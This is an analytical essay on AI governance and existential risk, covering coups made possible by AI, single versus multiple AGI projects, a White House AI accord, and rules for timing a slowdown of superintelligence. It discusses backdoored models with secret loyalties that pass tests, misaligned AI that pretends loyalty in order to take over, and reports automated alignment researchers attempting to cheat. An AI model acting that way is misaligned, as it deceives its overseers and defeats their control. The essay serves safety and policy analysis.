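Protection against natural disasters and most engineered pandemics does not require central control. People can prepare for them locally, and each improvement helps even if other countries do nothing. A rich coalition could pay for much of the world's protection without governing the countries it helped.

Preventing nuclear war requires cooperation between the states that have the weapons, but not a common ruler. Nuclear weapons are difficult to make because the materials are scarce, so governments and inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of facilities. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, even though there is no world government. The world is still far from completely safe, but it is much safer than the one Bostrom imagines, in which people could make nuclear bombs at home.

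Advanced AI is similar as long as it needs large numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make. The states that control the supply could agree on limits and enforce them on everyone else. If computers and methods improve until small groups can build dangerous systems with ordinary equipment, this coalition will lose much of its power. Safety will then depend either on defences that can resist a hostile AI or on rules that reach everyone who might build one.

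Nobody knows whether a weapon could be cheap to make, harm people everywhere and leave no time or means for defence. If such a weapon is possible, the world would need an authority that could enforce rules against it in every country, though many states could share that authority.

Independent powers might wait until such a weapon seemed likely before creating the authority, to avoid setting up a permanent one that might prove unnecessary. But suppose there is a 10% chance each century that someone discovers such a weapon, and that any failure to control it in time means extinction. To keep the risk of extinction to 0.1% a century, governments would have to act in time in 99 cases out of 100. They are unlikely to manage that if they start negotiating only after the discovery, so they would need to agree in advance on who could order inspections, in which circumstances, and how that authority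 would end.

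## What concentrated power costs

An authority able to enforce rules in every country could also oppress people everywhere. This applies to a treaty organisation as well as a conquering state, though an organisation that many states control together should be harder to abuse.

Protection by a dominant power therefore has three drawbacks. The struggle for dominance can cause a catastrophe. The winner can become a tyranny that nobody can remove, which would itself be a catastrophe. Even under a tolerable ruler, the future may be worth less than it would have been in a freer world.

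### Where the costs enter the calculation

In the earlier formula for the expected value of the future, a dominant power lowers the hazard. Its harms appear in the probability of each outcome and the value of each year. The risk of a war over dominance lowers the probability of every outcome in which humanity survives. The risk of tyranny shifts probability from benign rule to an outcome that may be worth nothing. A benign but stifling ruler lowers the value of each year without changing the probabilities.

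In the earlier four-outcome example, one power had a yearly hazard of 0.01%, so humanity could expect 10,000 more years under it. Suppose the bid for dominance has a 15% chance of destroying humanity, the winner has a 30% chance of being a tyrant under whom life is worth nothing, and a year under a benign ruler is worth 80% of a year in a free world. The bid is then worth 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 10,000, or about 4,800 years in a free world. More than half the value is lost, even though the yearly hazard after the victory is still 0.01%.

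A low chance of extinction doesn't settle whether a dominant power is a good idea, because a permanent tyranny can be an existential catastrophe even if people survive it. Someone who counted only extinctions would call that world a success, and might think it safer the harder the regime was to overthrow.

### How good the future under one power has to be

If a single power cuts the yearly risk of extinction to a tenth of what it would be among rivals, humanity can expect to last ten times as long. A year under that power then needs to be worth only a tenth as much as a year among rivals for the two outcomes to be equally good. This is a serious argument for accepting a mediocre ruler.

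The bar rises once we include the cost of getting there. If d is the chance that the struggle destroys humanity and t is the chance that the winner is a tyrant whose rule is worth nothing, a year of benign rule must be worth at least

0.1/[(1 − d)(1 − t)]

of a year among the rivals. With d at 15% and t at 30%, that is about 17%. If both are 50%, it is 40%.

For people who care mainly about the near future, a year under one power has to be worth much more to justify concentrating power, because a lower hazard takes a long time to make much difference. Suppose the yearly hazard is 0.1% among rivals and 0.01% under one power, and the transition itself does no harm. If only the next thousand years count, a year under one power has to be worth at least 66% as much as a year among rivals. If only the next fifty count, the figure is 98%, so hardly any loss of freedom would be worth accepting for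 the added protection.

The break-even also assumes that the rivals remain rivals forever. Suppose they have a 10% chance of soon becoming the well-coordinated world of the earlier example, with an expected future of 100,000 years. The rivals' expected future is then 10,900 years, compared with 10,000 under one power. For the two futures to be equally good, a year under one power would have to be worth more than a year of freedom. A permanent ruler removes the danger that rivals pose to each other, but also their chance of finding a better arrangement.

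### How a small group could seize power

Dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this limit, even in established democracies, by doing the work of those soldiers and officials.

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of twenty military units, and each has an independent 70% chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is less than 0.1%. If AI systems that always obey the plotter replace seventeen of the units, the chance rises to 34%.

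The simplest route to concentrated power is AI that is openly loyal to one person. A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with systems designed to follow his orders. Each replacement could be legal and save money. By the time he gave an illegal order, few people would be left who could disobey it.

Another route is a secret loyalty, where the people who train a model could make it serve them while it behaves normally in every test. A government might then buy it for military robots, without knowing that the robots would one day obey the head of an AI company. If AI systems also design their successors, each generation could build the same loyalty into the next. Testers would face the problem of hidden triggers that Finnveden and colleagues described.

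The third route is exclusive access, which requires no tampering. A few people at the leading AI project, or officials working with it, might be the only ones able to use models that are far better than any others at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. With these models, they could gradually gain influence until they were able to stage a coup. If AI is by then speeding up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large one before outsiders learned of it.

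| Route to a coup | Who could take it | Safeguards the paper proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI | Heads of state and military commanders | Rules that make military and government AI obey the law and refuse to help with a coup |
| Secret loyalty | People who train AI models | Independent audits, and several suppliers for critical systems |
| Exclusive access | Leaders of AI projects, and senior officials | Sharing the best systems with several institutions, and more government oversight of AI projects |

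These safeguards depend on one another. A rule that AI must refuse to help with a coup is of little use if a senior engineer can secretly train the AI to break it. Buying AI from several suppliers limits how much of an army someone could control through one secretly loyal model, but only if the suppliers don't all build on the same model.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that someone powerful enough to stage a coup could first remove the safeguards. But they argue that one person can't remove every safeguard alone, such as terms of service that a supplier has built into the system, and that some leaders would only think of seizing power if they saw a clear opportunity. This argument is stronger for a company executive, whom a government can arrest, than for a president who appoints the people who would make the arrest. That is a reason to adopt the rules before anyone knows who would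 gain from breaking them.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so there is no record from which to estimate its probability. But the argument requires only AI that can replace enough of the people a ruler depends on, not superintelligence that transforms everything.

### Why better alignment can raise the risk of tyranny

Each of the three routes depends on AI that reliably obeys, because a plotter whose robots might ignore or report him would be taking a great risk. Progress on making AI obedient therefore makes it more useful both for protecting people and for ruling them.

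Suppose that if AI obeys its controllers, there is a 20% chance that one of them uses it to set up a lasting tyranny and an 80% chance of a good outcome. Raising the chance of obedience from 50% to 90% then cuts the chance of misalignment from 50% to 10% and raises the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 72%. This is a large improvement, but it also raises the chance of tyranny from 10% to 18%, which someone who tracked only misalignment would miss.

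An AI that obeyed most orders but refused to help anyone seize power would weaken this link. If such refusals cut the 20% chance of tyranny to 5%, the total risk would be 4.5% even with obedience at 90%. But someone has to decide which orders count as an attempt to seize power. A president who sends troops into a city during a disputed election may be defending the constitution or overthrowing it, and an AI that wrongly refused to help could let someone else's coup succeed.

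A coup could also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. The plotter has to give AI systems weapons and authority and get rid of the people who could have stopped them. If the systems were only pretending to be loyal, the plotter would already have done much of what they needed to take power themselves.

### Takeover by people or by AI

The case for accepting some risk of tyranny to make AI obedient depends partly on how bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI takeover. Davidson (2025) leans tentatively towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, in what he calls a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. The intuitive argument against this view is that even a tyrant probably wants a world with people in it.

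He expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. Evolution favored selfishness whenever people could get away with it, whereas developers reward AI models for being helpful and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than a society can monitor its members.

But an AI that seizes power is atypical, because any training meant to prevent that has failed. AI values may also vary much more than human values, so the worst could be very bad. Davidson replies that whether an AI seizes power depends more on its respect for law and people's freedom than on its long-term goals. Training might fail to instill that respect and still make the AI care about human welfare.

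People who seize power also tend to be more ruthless than average. If one official in a hundred is ruthless, and ruthless officials are fifty times as likely as others to attempt a coup, about a third of attempts will come from ruthless officials. Davidson points out that rulers often do terrible things to keep power, and that a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to. But security and wealth wouldn't restrain a ruler who enjoyed cruelty or wanted revenge. Davidson thinks an AI is much less likely to have these motives.

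He also gives a lot of weight to competence. A human ruler might mishandle threats from others or allow a dangerous technology to spread, mistakes that a much more intelligent AI would avoid. But he concedes that a human ruler who took advice from AI could do equally well, which weakens the argument.

Davidson's own objection to his view is that companies may train future models more on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward only success. An AI shaped mostly by such tasks might care about efficiency and progress, and use the future for projects with little value to anyone. He still expects some training in kindness to have an effect.

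A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled earlier discussions concluding that a human takeover is probably better in expectation than an AI takeover. The commenter also said that readers were treating the title's "might be" as "will be".

Davidson's evidence is weakest on the most important point, which is how an AI system would behave once nobody could stop it. Today's models are kind under human supervision, but that is poor evidence of how such a system would behave, and one planning to take over would have good reason to seem kind. We at least know from history what human tyrants are like. I would not make either kind of takeover more likely in order to avoid the other. Few decisions require that choice, because audits that can find a loyalty someone has hidden in a model should also help find a harmful goal the model has acquired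 by accident.

### If tyranny is worse than extinction

So far we have counted a year of tyranny as worth nothing, the same as a year after extinction. Many people under harsh dictatorships have still wanted to live, so life under ordinary repression may well be better than extinction. But a regime that deliberately caused suffering on a huge scale could be worse than extinction, and protecting it from other catastrophes would then do harm.

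Suppose a fifth of the futures under one power are tyrannies, and that tyrannies and other futures under one power both last 10,000 years on average. If one year of tyranny cancels out 3.5 good years, betting on one power is worth no more than the 1,000 years expected under rival powers. If it cancels out more than four, the bet is worse than certain extinction.

A tyranny might also last longer than a benign government, because it could forbid every change that threatened it. How long it would last therefore matters as much as how probable it is. If it lasted ten times as long, each year of tyranny would need to cancel only about a third of a good year to make the rivals the better choice.

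Making AI obedient can likewise do more harm than good. Suppose misaligned AI would cause extinction, obedient AI leads to tyranny 20% of the time, and good and bad futures last equally long. Making AI more obedient then does good overall unless a year of tyranny outweighs more than four good years. Someone who thinks tyranny is that bad should work on preventing coups before working on obedience. Preventing coups is also worthwhile if tyranny is less bad than that, so people who disagree about how tyranny compares with extinction can still agree to start with it.

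### One AI project or several

Some plans would combine the leading AI companies of the United States and its allies into a single project to build AGI. This alone would not create a singleton, since China could continue its own AI development. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI progress accelerates enough, the first project to succeed could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

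A single Western AGI project would end the race between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to stay ahead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubts that this would improve safety much. Governments could regulate several companies, and competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and want to appear responsible.

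Pooling computer chips in one American project might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to slow down at the dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own resources or trying to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Pausing might also be politically difficult for a project whose purpose was to beat China.

It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but spies would have a stronger motive to attack it. Forethought suggests that a single project would do more to keep models away from weaker groups, such as terrorists, than from China, which would have the means and motive to keep trying to steal them.

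If each project has an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned AI that escapes, the chance that at least one of five projects does so is about 23%. This is a reason to prefer a single project, as long as it is no more reckless than the five would have been. The difference is smaller if all the projects use the same methods, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

However, a single project would make all three routes to a coup easier. Its leaders would have no rival with comparable models, and they could keep the best systems to themselves without losing customers. Fewer outside experts would be able to detect a secret loyalty. The project would also be close to the government, so fewer people could stop a president and a project director who wanted to abuse it.

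Good design could reduce these risks. Many companies might be allowed to adapt and sell the project's models. In one proposal, the single project would carry out only the first and most expensive stage of training and could not sell services or lobby politicians. Forethought objects that such limits are less robust than real competition because a government can reverse them. Its best guess, held with great uncertainty, is that centralising would do more harm than good.

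A project run jointly by many governments would answer part of this objection, since no single president could direct it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects work on how desirable such a project would be and its best feasible form, though Forethought describes most of the work as unfinished and has no current plans to continue it. Joint control would help most against a coup by one member, and less against a secret loyalty planted by the project's own engineers, because there would be no independent project to compare results with.

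### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a middle course between a national project and companies with few owners. One or several corporations would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. In Bostrom's example, one country might own up to 20%. The host government could still block unsafe products, but would promise not to seize the company or force foreigners to sell. Some data centres would be abroad to make seizure harder.

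Bostrom wants to use property rights because countries already have laws and courts to protect them, whereas a new institution would be untested. Wide ownership of the company would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend its independence. Rivals who shared in its profits might be less desperate to overtake or sabotage it.

He argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a national project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake.

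Both numbers describe extreme inequality, and neither shows who makes the decisions. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while shares in a special class that might go to founders carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the special class, and the public held the rest as ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom calls the numbers purely illustrative and says that votes should ideally be spread widely too. Otherwise, the model could distribute the profits of AGI around the world but leave a handful of people in control of it.

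He concedes several other weaknesses. People in poor countries would have very little influence, though their governments or charities could buy shares for them. The host government might restrict exports of the best systems, so rivals would still have reason to build their own. And if AI advances very quickly, regulation won't keep up, and much will depend on the character of the people in key positions. He suggests close cooperation between the company and the government in that case, which would bring back some of the risks of a national project.

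In June 2026, an American order cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models, which illustrates the problem with exports. A foreign shareholder would have kept a claim on the profits but lost the use of the models. Property rights also protect people only while a court can enforce them. They could discourage the early steps towards a coup, but shareholders could not stop a ruler who already had an army of loyal machines.

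Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one corporation or several, though having several keeps more of the checks against a coup. He presents the whole model as an option for the period before superintelligence, one that the current system already roughly resembles. In a preamble, he adds that he is not strongly convinced of it.

### The White House accord as a test of present checks

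On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document that the companies adopted voluntarily, and reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

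Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises that an external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment, and that an independent board committee will receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes any problems.

These are checks on accidents and dangerous capabilities more than on the people in charge. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the aim of ensuring that the technology "behaves as intended", but a model with a secret loyalty also behaves as intended by the person who planted that loyalty. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and none of the wording quoted in the article restricts how executives may use unreleased models.

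An external auditor could still find a secret loyalty, if it looked for one and had access to the training data. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Each company will hire its own auditor, which may not want to lose a client.

The board committee may be the most useful part, because independent directors could learn of abuses that a chief executive wanted to hide. How much they could do would depend on who controls the company, since a founder with most of the votes can usually replace directors who oppose him. Bostrom noted in 2025 that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Meta and in Alphabet, which owns Google.

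The accord also doesn't limit what the government does with AI. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Because its members are senior administration officials, it is poorly placed to check a president who wanted to misuse AI.

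The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December that the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. Missing a deadline would not break any law, although the accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into legislation later. Such legislation would do more against coups if it required auditors to search for secret loyalties and report their findings to someone outside both the company and the White House.

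## How these conditions change the case for waiting

A law requiring auditors to search for secret loyalties takes time to pass, and treaties and inspections take longer. Delaying superintelligence would give governments that time and give researchers longer to work on alignment. But powerful people could also use the delay to gain more power. Under Binder's rule, humanity should wait as long as the chance of alignment grows faster in proportion than the background hazard, but the rule doesn't account for who controls the superintelligence.

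### A timing rule that includes control

With control included, the best date to launch comes when

p′/p + g′/g = m,

where p is the chance of alignment, m is the background hazard, and g (written c earlier) is the chance that control is good enough for lasting safety, given alignment. This extension of Binder's rule comes from no published source, and it counts bad control as no better than extinction.

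As before, a constant g drops out, however small it is, so only its trend affects the best date.

Suppose, for illustration, that the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and that the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. If g starts at 50%, launching at once gives a 40% chance of a good outcome. The gain from waiting depends on what happens to control:

| Control during the wait | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome at that date |
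|---|---|---|
| g stays at 50% | About 30 years | 48% |
| The chance of bad control falls by 2% of its value each year | About 118 years | 85% |
| g shrinks by 0.2% of its value each year | About 19 years | 46% |

When control improves by 2% a year, the chance of bad control falls more slowly than the transition risk. After 30 years the transition risk is down to 1%, but the chance of bad control is still 27%. Most of the benefit of waiting comes well before year 118, since a 60-year wait already gives an 80% chance of a good outcome. When g shrinks slowly, waiting 30 years instead of 19 lowers the chance of a good outcome by less than one percentage point. Launching immediately is best only if g shrinks by more than about 2.4% a year.

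The rule fails for someone who cares only about a limited period, because the level of g then matters a great deal. Suppose the only goal is for humanity to survive the next hundred years, and g is fixed at 50%. Launching in year 30 gives a 48% chance of survival, while never launching gives about 90%. Launching would be better only if g were above 94%.

The rule also needs changing if failed protection still leaves something of value. If life under bad control is worth half as much as life under good control, improving control brings less benefit, and the wait falls from 118 years to about 83.

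### Protection from weaker AI during a delay

In the rule, m should be the hazard people face while they wait, given the AI they already have. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens, screening DNA orders and counting missiles need only narrow tools, so only the protection that weaker AI can't provide should count as a reason to hurry.

In an earlier example, superintelligence cut the background hazard from 0.1% a year to 0.02%, so a ten-year delay added about 0.8 percentage points of risk. If weaker AI lowered the hazard to 0.05% a year during the delay, waiting would add only about 0.3 points.

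A pause can be designed to keep these benefits. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. To enforce it, a government could require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models. Vaccine researchers could then keep using today's AI, and might be able to use more of it than they do now.

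Weaker AI may also make the wait more dangerous. Besides the new weapons and the risk of war mentioned earlier, Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI could destabilise politics and weaken people's ability to tell what is true. This could also affect who controls AI, because voters and officials who can't agree on basic facts will find it harder to stop someone from seizing power.

The best wait in years, for different hazards, is:

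| Yearly hazard while waiting | g constant | Bad control falls 2% a year | g shrinks 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 37 | 151 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 118 | 19 |
| 0.5% | 14 | 47 | 11 |
| 1% | 8 | 26 | 6 |

These figures assume that the hazard stays constant during the wait and that a successful launch ends it. Even at 1% a year, ten times the original hazard, launching immediately is not the best choice in any column.

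Bostrom's model gives much shorter waits because it counts ordinary deaths. With the same 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, he calculates that the best delay is 8.1 months. If people also discount the future by 3% a year, the delay rises to 2.6 years.

Medical progress could justify an even longer wait. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years would now. Specialised AI weaker than AGI might produce such a breakthrough, which could remove much of his reason for haste.

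He also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Once a system capable of AGI exists, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. He advises developing such a system quickly and then being prepared to pause briefly before full deployment.

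Rushing to AGI and then pausing is a good plan for alignment but a poor one for control. A legislature can't study a new model for three months and produce a working treaty. If the chance of bad control falls by 2% of its value each year, a six-month pause reduces it from 50% to 49.5%. Governments would therefore have to do most of the work on control before the pause, and rushing would leave them less time for it.

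### How a pause can make control worse

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several of them concern control:

| What goes wrong with the pause | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Development continues underground or in less cooperative states | Less scrupulous people build the first superintelligence |
| The pause exempts national security | AI moves into the military, with less oversight and a higher risk of a coup |
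| States suspect each other of cheating | Secret programmes, or open conflict |
| Governments build a strong apparatus to enforce the pause | Society becomes more totalitarian |
| Hardware and algorithms keep improving | AI advances explosively after the pause, or becomes dangerous on consumer hardware that nobody can regulate |

He adds that an economic slump could make people see the world as a fight over fixed resources, and that a brief pause could become a permanent ban, in which case nobody would ever get the protection.

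Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures. Some could also happen without a pause, because a race gives governments reasons for secrecy and military control. The list is more useful for choosing between kinds of pause than for deciding whether to pause at all.

A pause has the fewest side effects when a leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Nobody has to build an enforcement system, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom notes that any lead currently amounts to months. A moratorium imposed by one government could last longer, but with more risk of militarisation and of leaders using AI to seize power. An international ban with good inspections might avoid those dangers, but it would be more likely to become permanent, and its enforcers might eventually become oppressive.

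Bostrom also suggests a more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. This seems the most likely of these options to improve control. Both governments would gain experience of inspecting each other, and the fixed period would make it harder for either to turn an emergency power into a permanent one.

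### Leaders who fear for their own survival

The best launch date for humanity may not be the best for whoever makes the decision. Binder points out that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and so face a higher yearly risk of destruction (m). A government that feared nuclear war might put this risk at nearly 1%. With safety progress of 10% a year, it should launch once the transition risk falls to 9%, whereas humanity as a whole should wait until it falls to 1%. Starting from a transition risk of 20%, the government would launch after about eight years instead of 30.

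Binder concludes that publishing safety research could increase total risk. If a new technique makes AI somewhat safer, a frightened government may decide that the risk is now acceptable, although it is still too high for everyone else.

Publishing a safety technique can increase the risk only if the government would otherwise have waited for a safer option. Suppose the transition risk is 12%, and a treaty that will hold everyone to a 1% limit is two years away. Without the technique, the government needs almost three years to reach its own 9% threshold, so the treaty takes effect before it launches. If the technique cuts the risk to 8% today, the government launches today instead of waiting for the 1% limit. If no treaty were coming, publishing the technique would have made the launch safer.

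A government's fear for its own position also changes g. A government tends to see control of AI as good when it holds that control, so it sees little benefit in waiting for better international institutions. If a rival is catching up, the government's own g is shrinking. Suppose its chance of developing the AI first falls by 5% a year, and it considers losing to the rival as bad as extinction. With m at 1%, it should then accept a transition risk of up to about 38%.

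*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that in a future race, officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Danger may also make people more impatient. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Growiec and Prettner found that higher existential risk leads people to discount the future more and so invest less in reducing that risk.

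But few defeats would be as bad as extinction, and a government can influence how fast its rival moves. *Against racing to AGI* argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize, and that racing isn't in the racer's own interest because it makes opponents more likely to race too. In the example, if one government held back and its rival slowed down in response, the first government's chance of being first would stop falling and the acceptable risk would return to 9%.

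### Why companies keep racing

Companies face a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

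Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the winner can expect to lose by reaching AGI. For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 40%, winning is worth 60 − 40, or 20. If more competition raises the risk to 60%, winning is worth 40 − 60, or −20. But letting a rival win is worth −60, so each firm still prefers to be first. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), firms suffer the catastrophe whether they take part or not, so "they may as well participate".

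According to the same article, this helps explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A rule that slows everyone removes the pressure to cut corners. A firm can also help on its own by credibly committing to move more slowly, because in the model its competitors then slow down too.

Governments could reduce the number of firms, restrict their resources or start a cautious public project, but each policy helps only under some conditions. Restricting computing power can backfire when there are few firms, since a firm with more resources may spend some of them on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

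The model measures the risk of doom, so its result about consolidation concerns only p. It doesn't show what the surviving firms would do with an AI that obeyed them, and Forethought's work on a single Western project gives reasons to fear that fewer projects would make a coup easier. If consolidation raised p from 70% to 80% but lowered g from 50% to 40%, the chance of getting both would fall from 35% to 32%. Consolidation would therefore need to come with strong checks on the remaining firms.

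### Whether alignment research is speeding up

In August 2026, Anthropic published some of the most encouraging evidence about p. Its AI model, Claude, acted as an automated alignment researcher and tried to correct ten known faults in other models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, Claude read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it and tried again.

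*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes five copies of the system working in parallel for up to 48 hours, mostly on small models. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between a model's original performance and a perfect score the new training closed. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also worked on a test the system had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

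On deception, the automated system closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods from six experienced human researchers. Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the system's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Anthropic also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one, which matters if people hope to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, close to the 72% closed in the version Anthropic released.

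This shows that research on known faults can go much faster. The researchers chose faults that public tests can already measure, so they could use test scores to judge whether a fix worked. A superintelligence might fail in ways nobody has learned to measure, and people would then have to rely on their own flawed judgement. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. When it monitored about 1,600 records of the automated researchers' work, it found attempts to cheat in 39.

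Suppose half of the 20% transition risk comes from faults that researchers can measure, and automation makes that half fall by 50% a year, while the other half falls by only 5% a year. The slower half then determines the best wait, which is about 33 years with constant g, slightly longer than in the original example.

Other evidence is mixed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. But Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. That is worrying if teams of agents will do the alignment research.

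If alignment research does speed up, control will matter more to the timing. Doubling the rate of safety progress from 10% to 20% a year cuts the best wait from 30 years to about 18 if g is constant. But if the chance of bad control is falling by 2% a year, the best wait is about 118 years with either rate, because by then almost all the remaining danger comes from bad control.

### A verified slowdown until 2040

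The most detailed recent plan for improving both alignment and control is *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors published through the AI Futures Project in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox describe the extra decade as time to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep everything reversible.

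In *A short summary of AI 2040*, both countries declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs. After long negotiations they resume training, but frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. The companies keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret because terrorists or covert projects could misuse them.

Tracking the chips would be the easiest part of the inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records could help trace the rest.

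The plan is also meant to discourage cheating. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its computers there rather than lose them, so neither could use those computers to race ahead.

The paper argues for this over a complete halt because a halt probably wouldn't last. It cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons but collapsed after thirty years. If a halt collapsed, the race might resume in worse conditions. The paper acknowledges that a halt would be better if the agreement were stable and more capable AI did little to help with safety research.

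In the example with a 20% transition risk and a 50% chance of bad control that falls by 2% a year, a ten-year delay raises the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 54%. The delay would still be worthwhile if control got somewhat worse, as long as g, the chance of good control, did not fall below about 44%. The delay could therefore remain worthwhile despite some of the failures on Bostrom's list, though a successful secret project or a war over cheating could easily outweigh its benefit.

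The plan is weakest if the treaty breaks down early. During the slowdown, countries would keep building data centres to help with alignment research. If the treaty then failed and the data centres survived, AI could advance faster than it would have without the treaty. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building the data centres makes sense only if the inspections and the arrangements for destroying the computers are both reliable.

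Political opposition may stop the plan in *AI 2040* before these conditions matter. The plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that these are the terms Washington is least likely to accept, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. *AI 2040* itself predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen.

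More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. These steps would go well beyond the incident reports the two governments have agreed to share, and beyond the voluntary White House accord, which does not bind foreign companies.

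There may be little time to build any of this. In November 2026, AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Eight days later, the group proposed pacing AI by reallocating computing power. If the forecast is right, the first steps of a slowdown would have to rely on things governments can already check, such as which customers receive AI chips, because jointly built inspectors don't exist yet.
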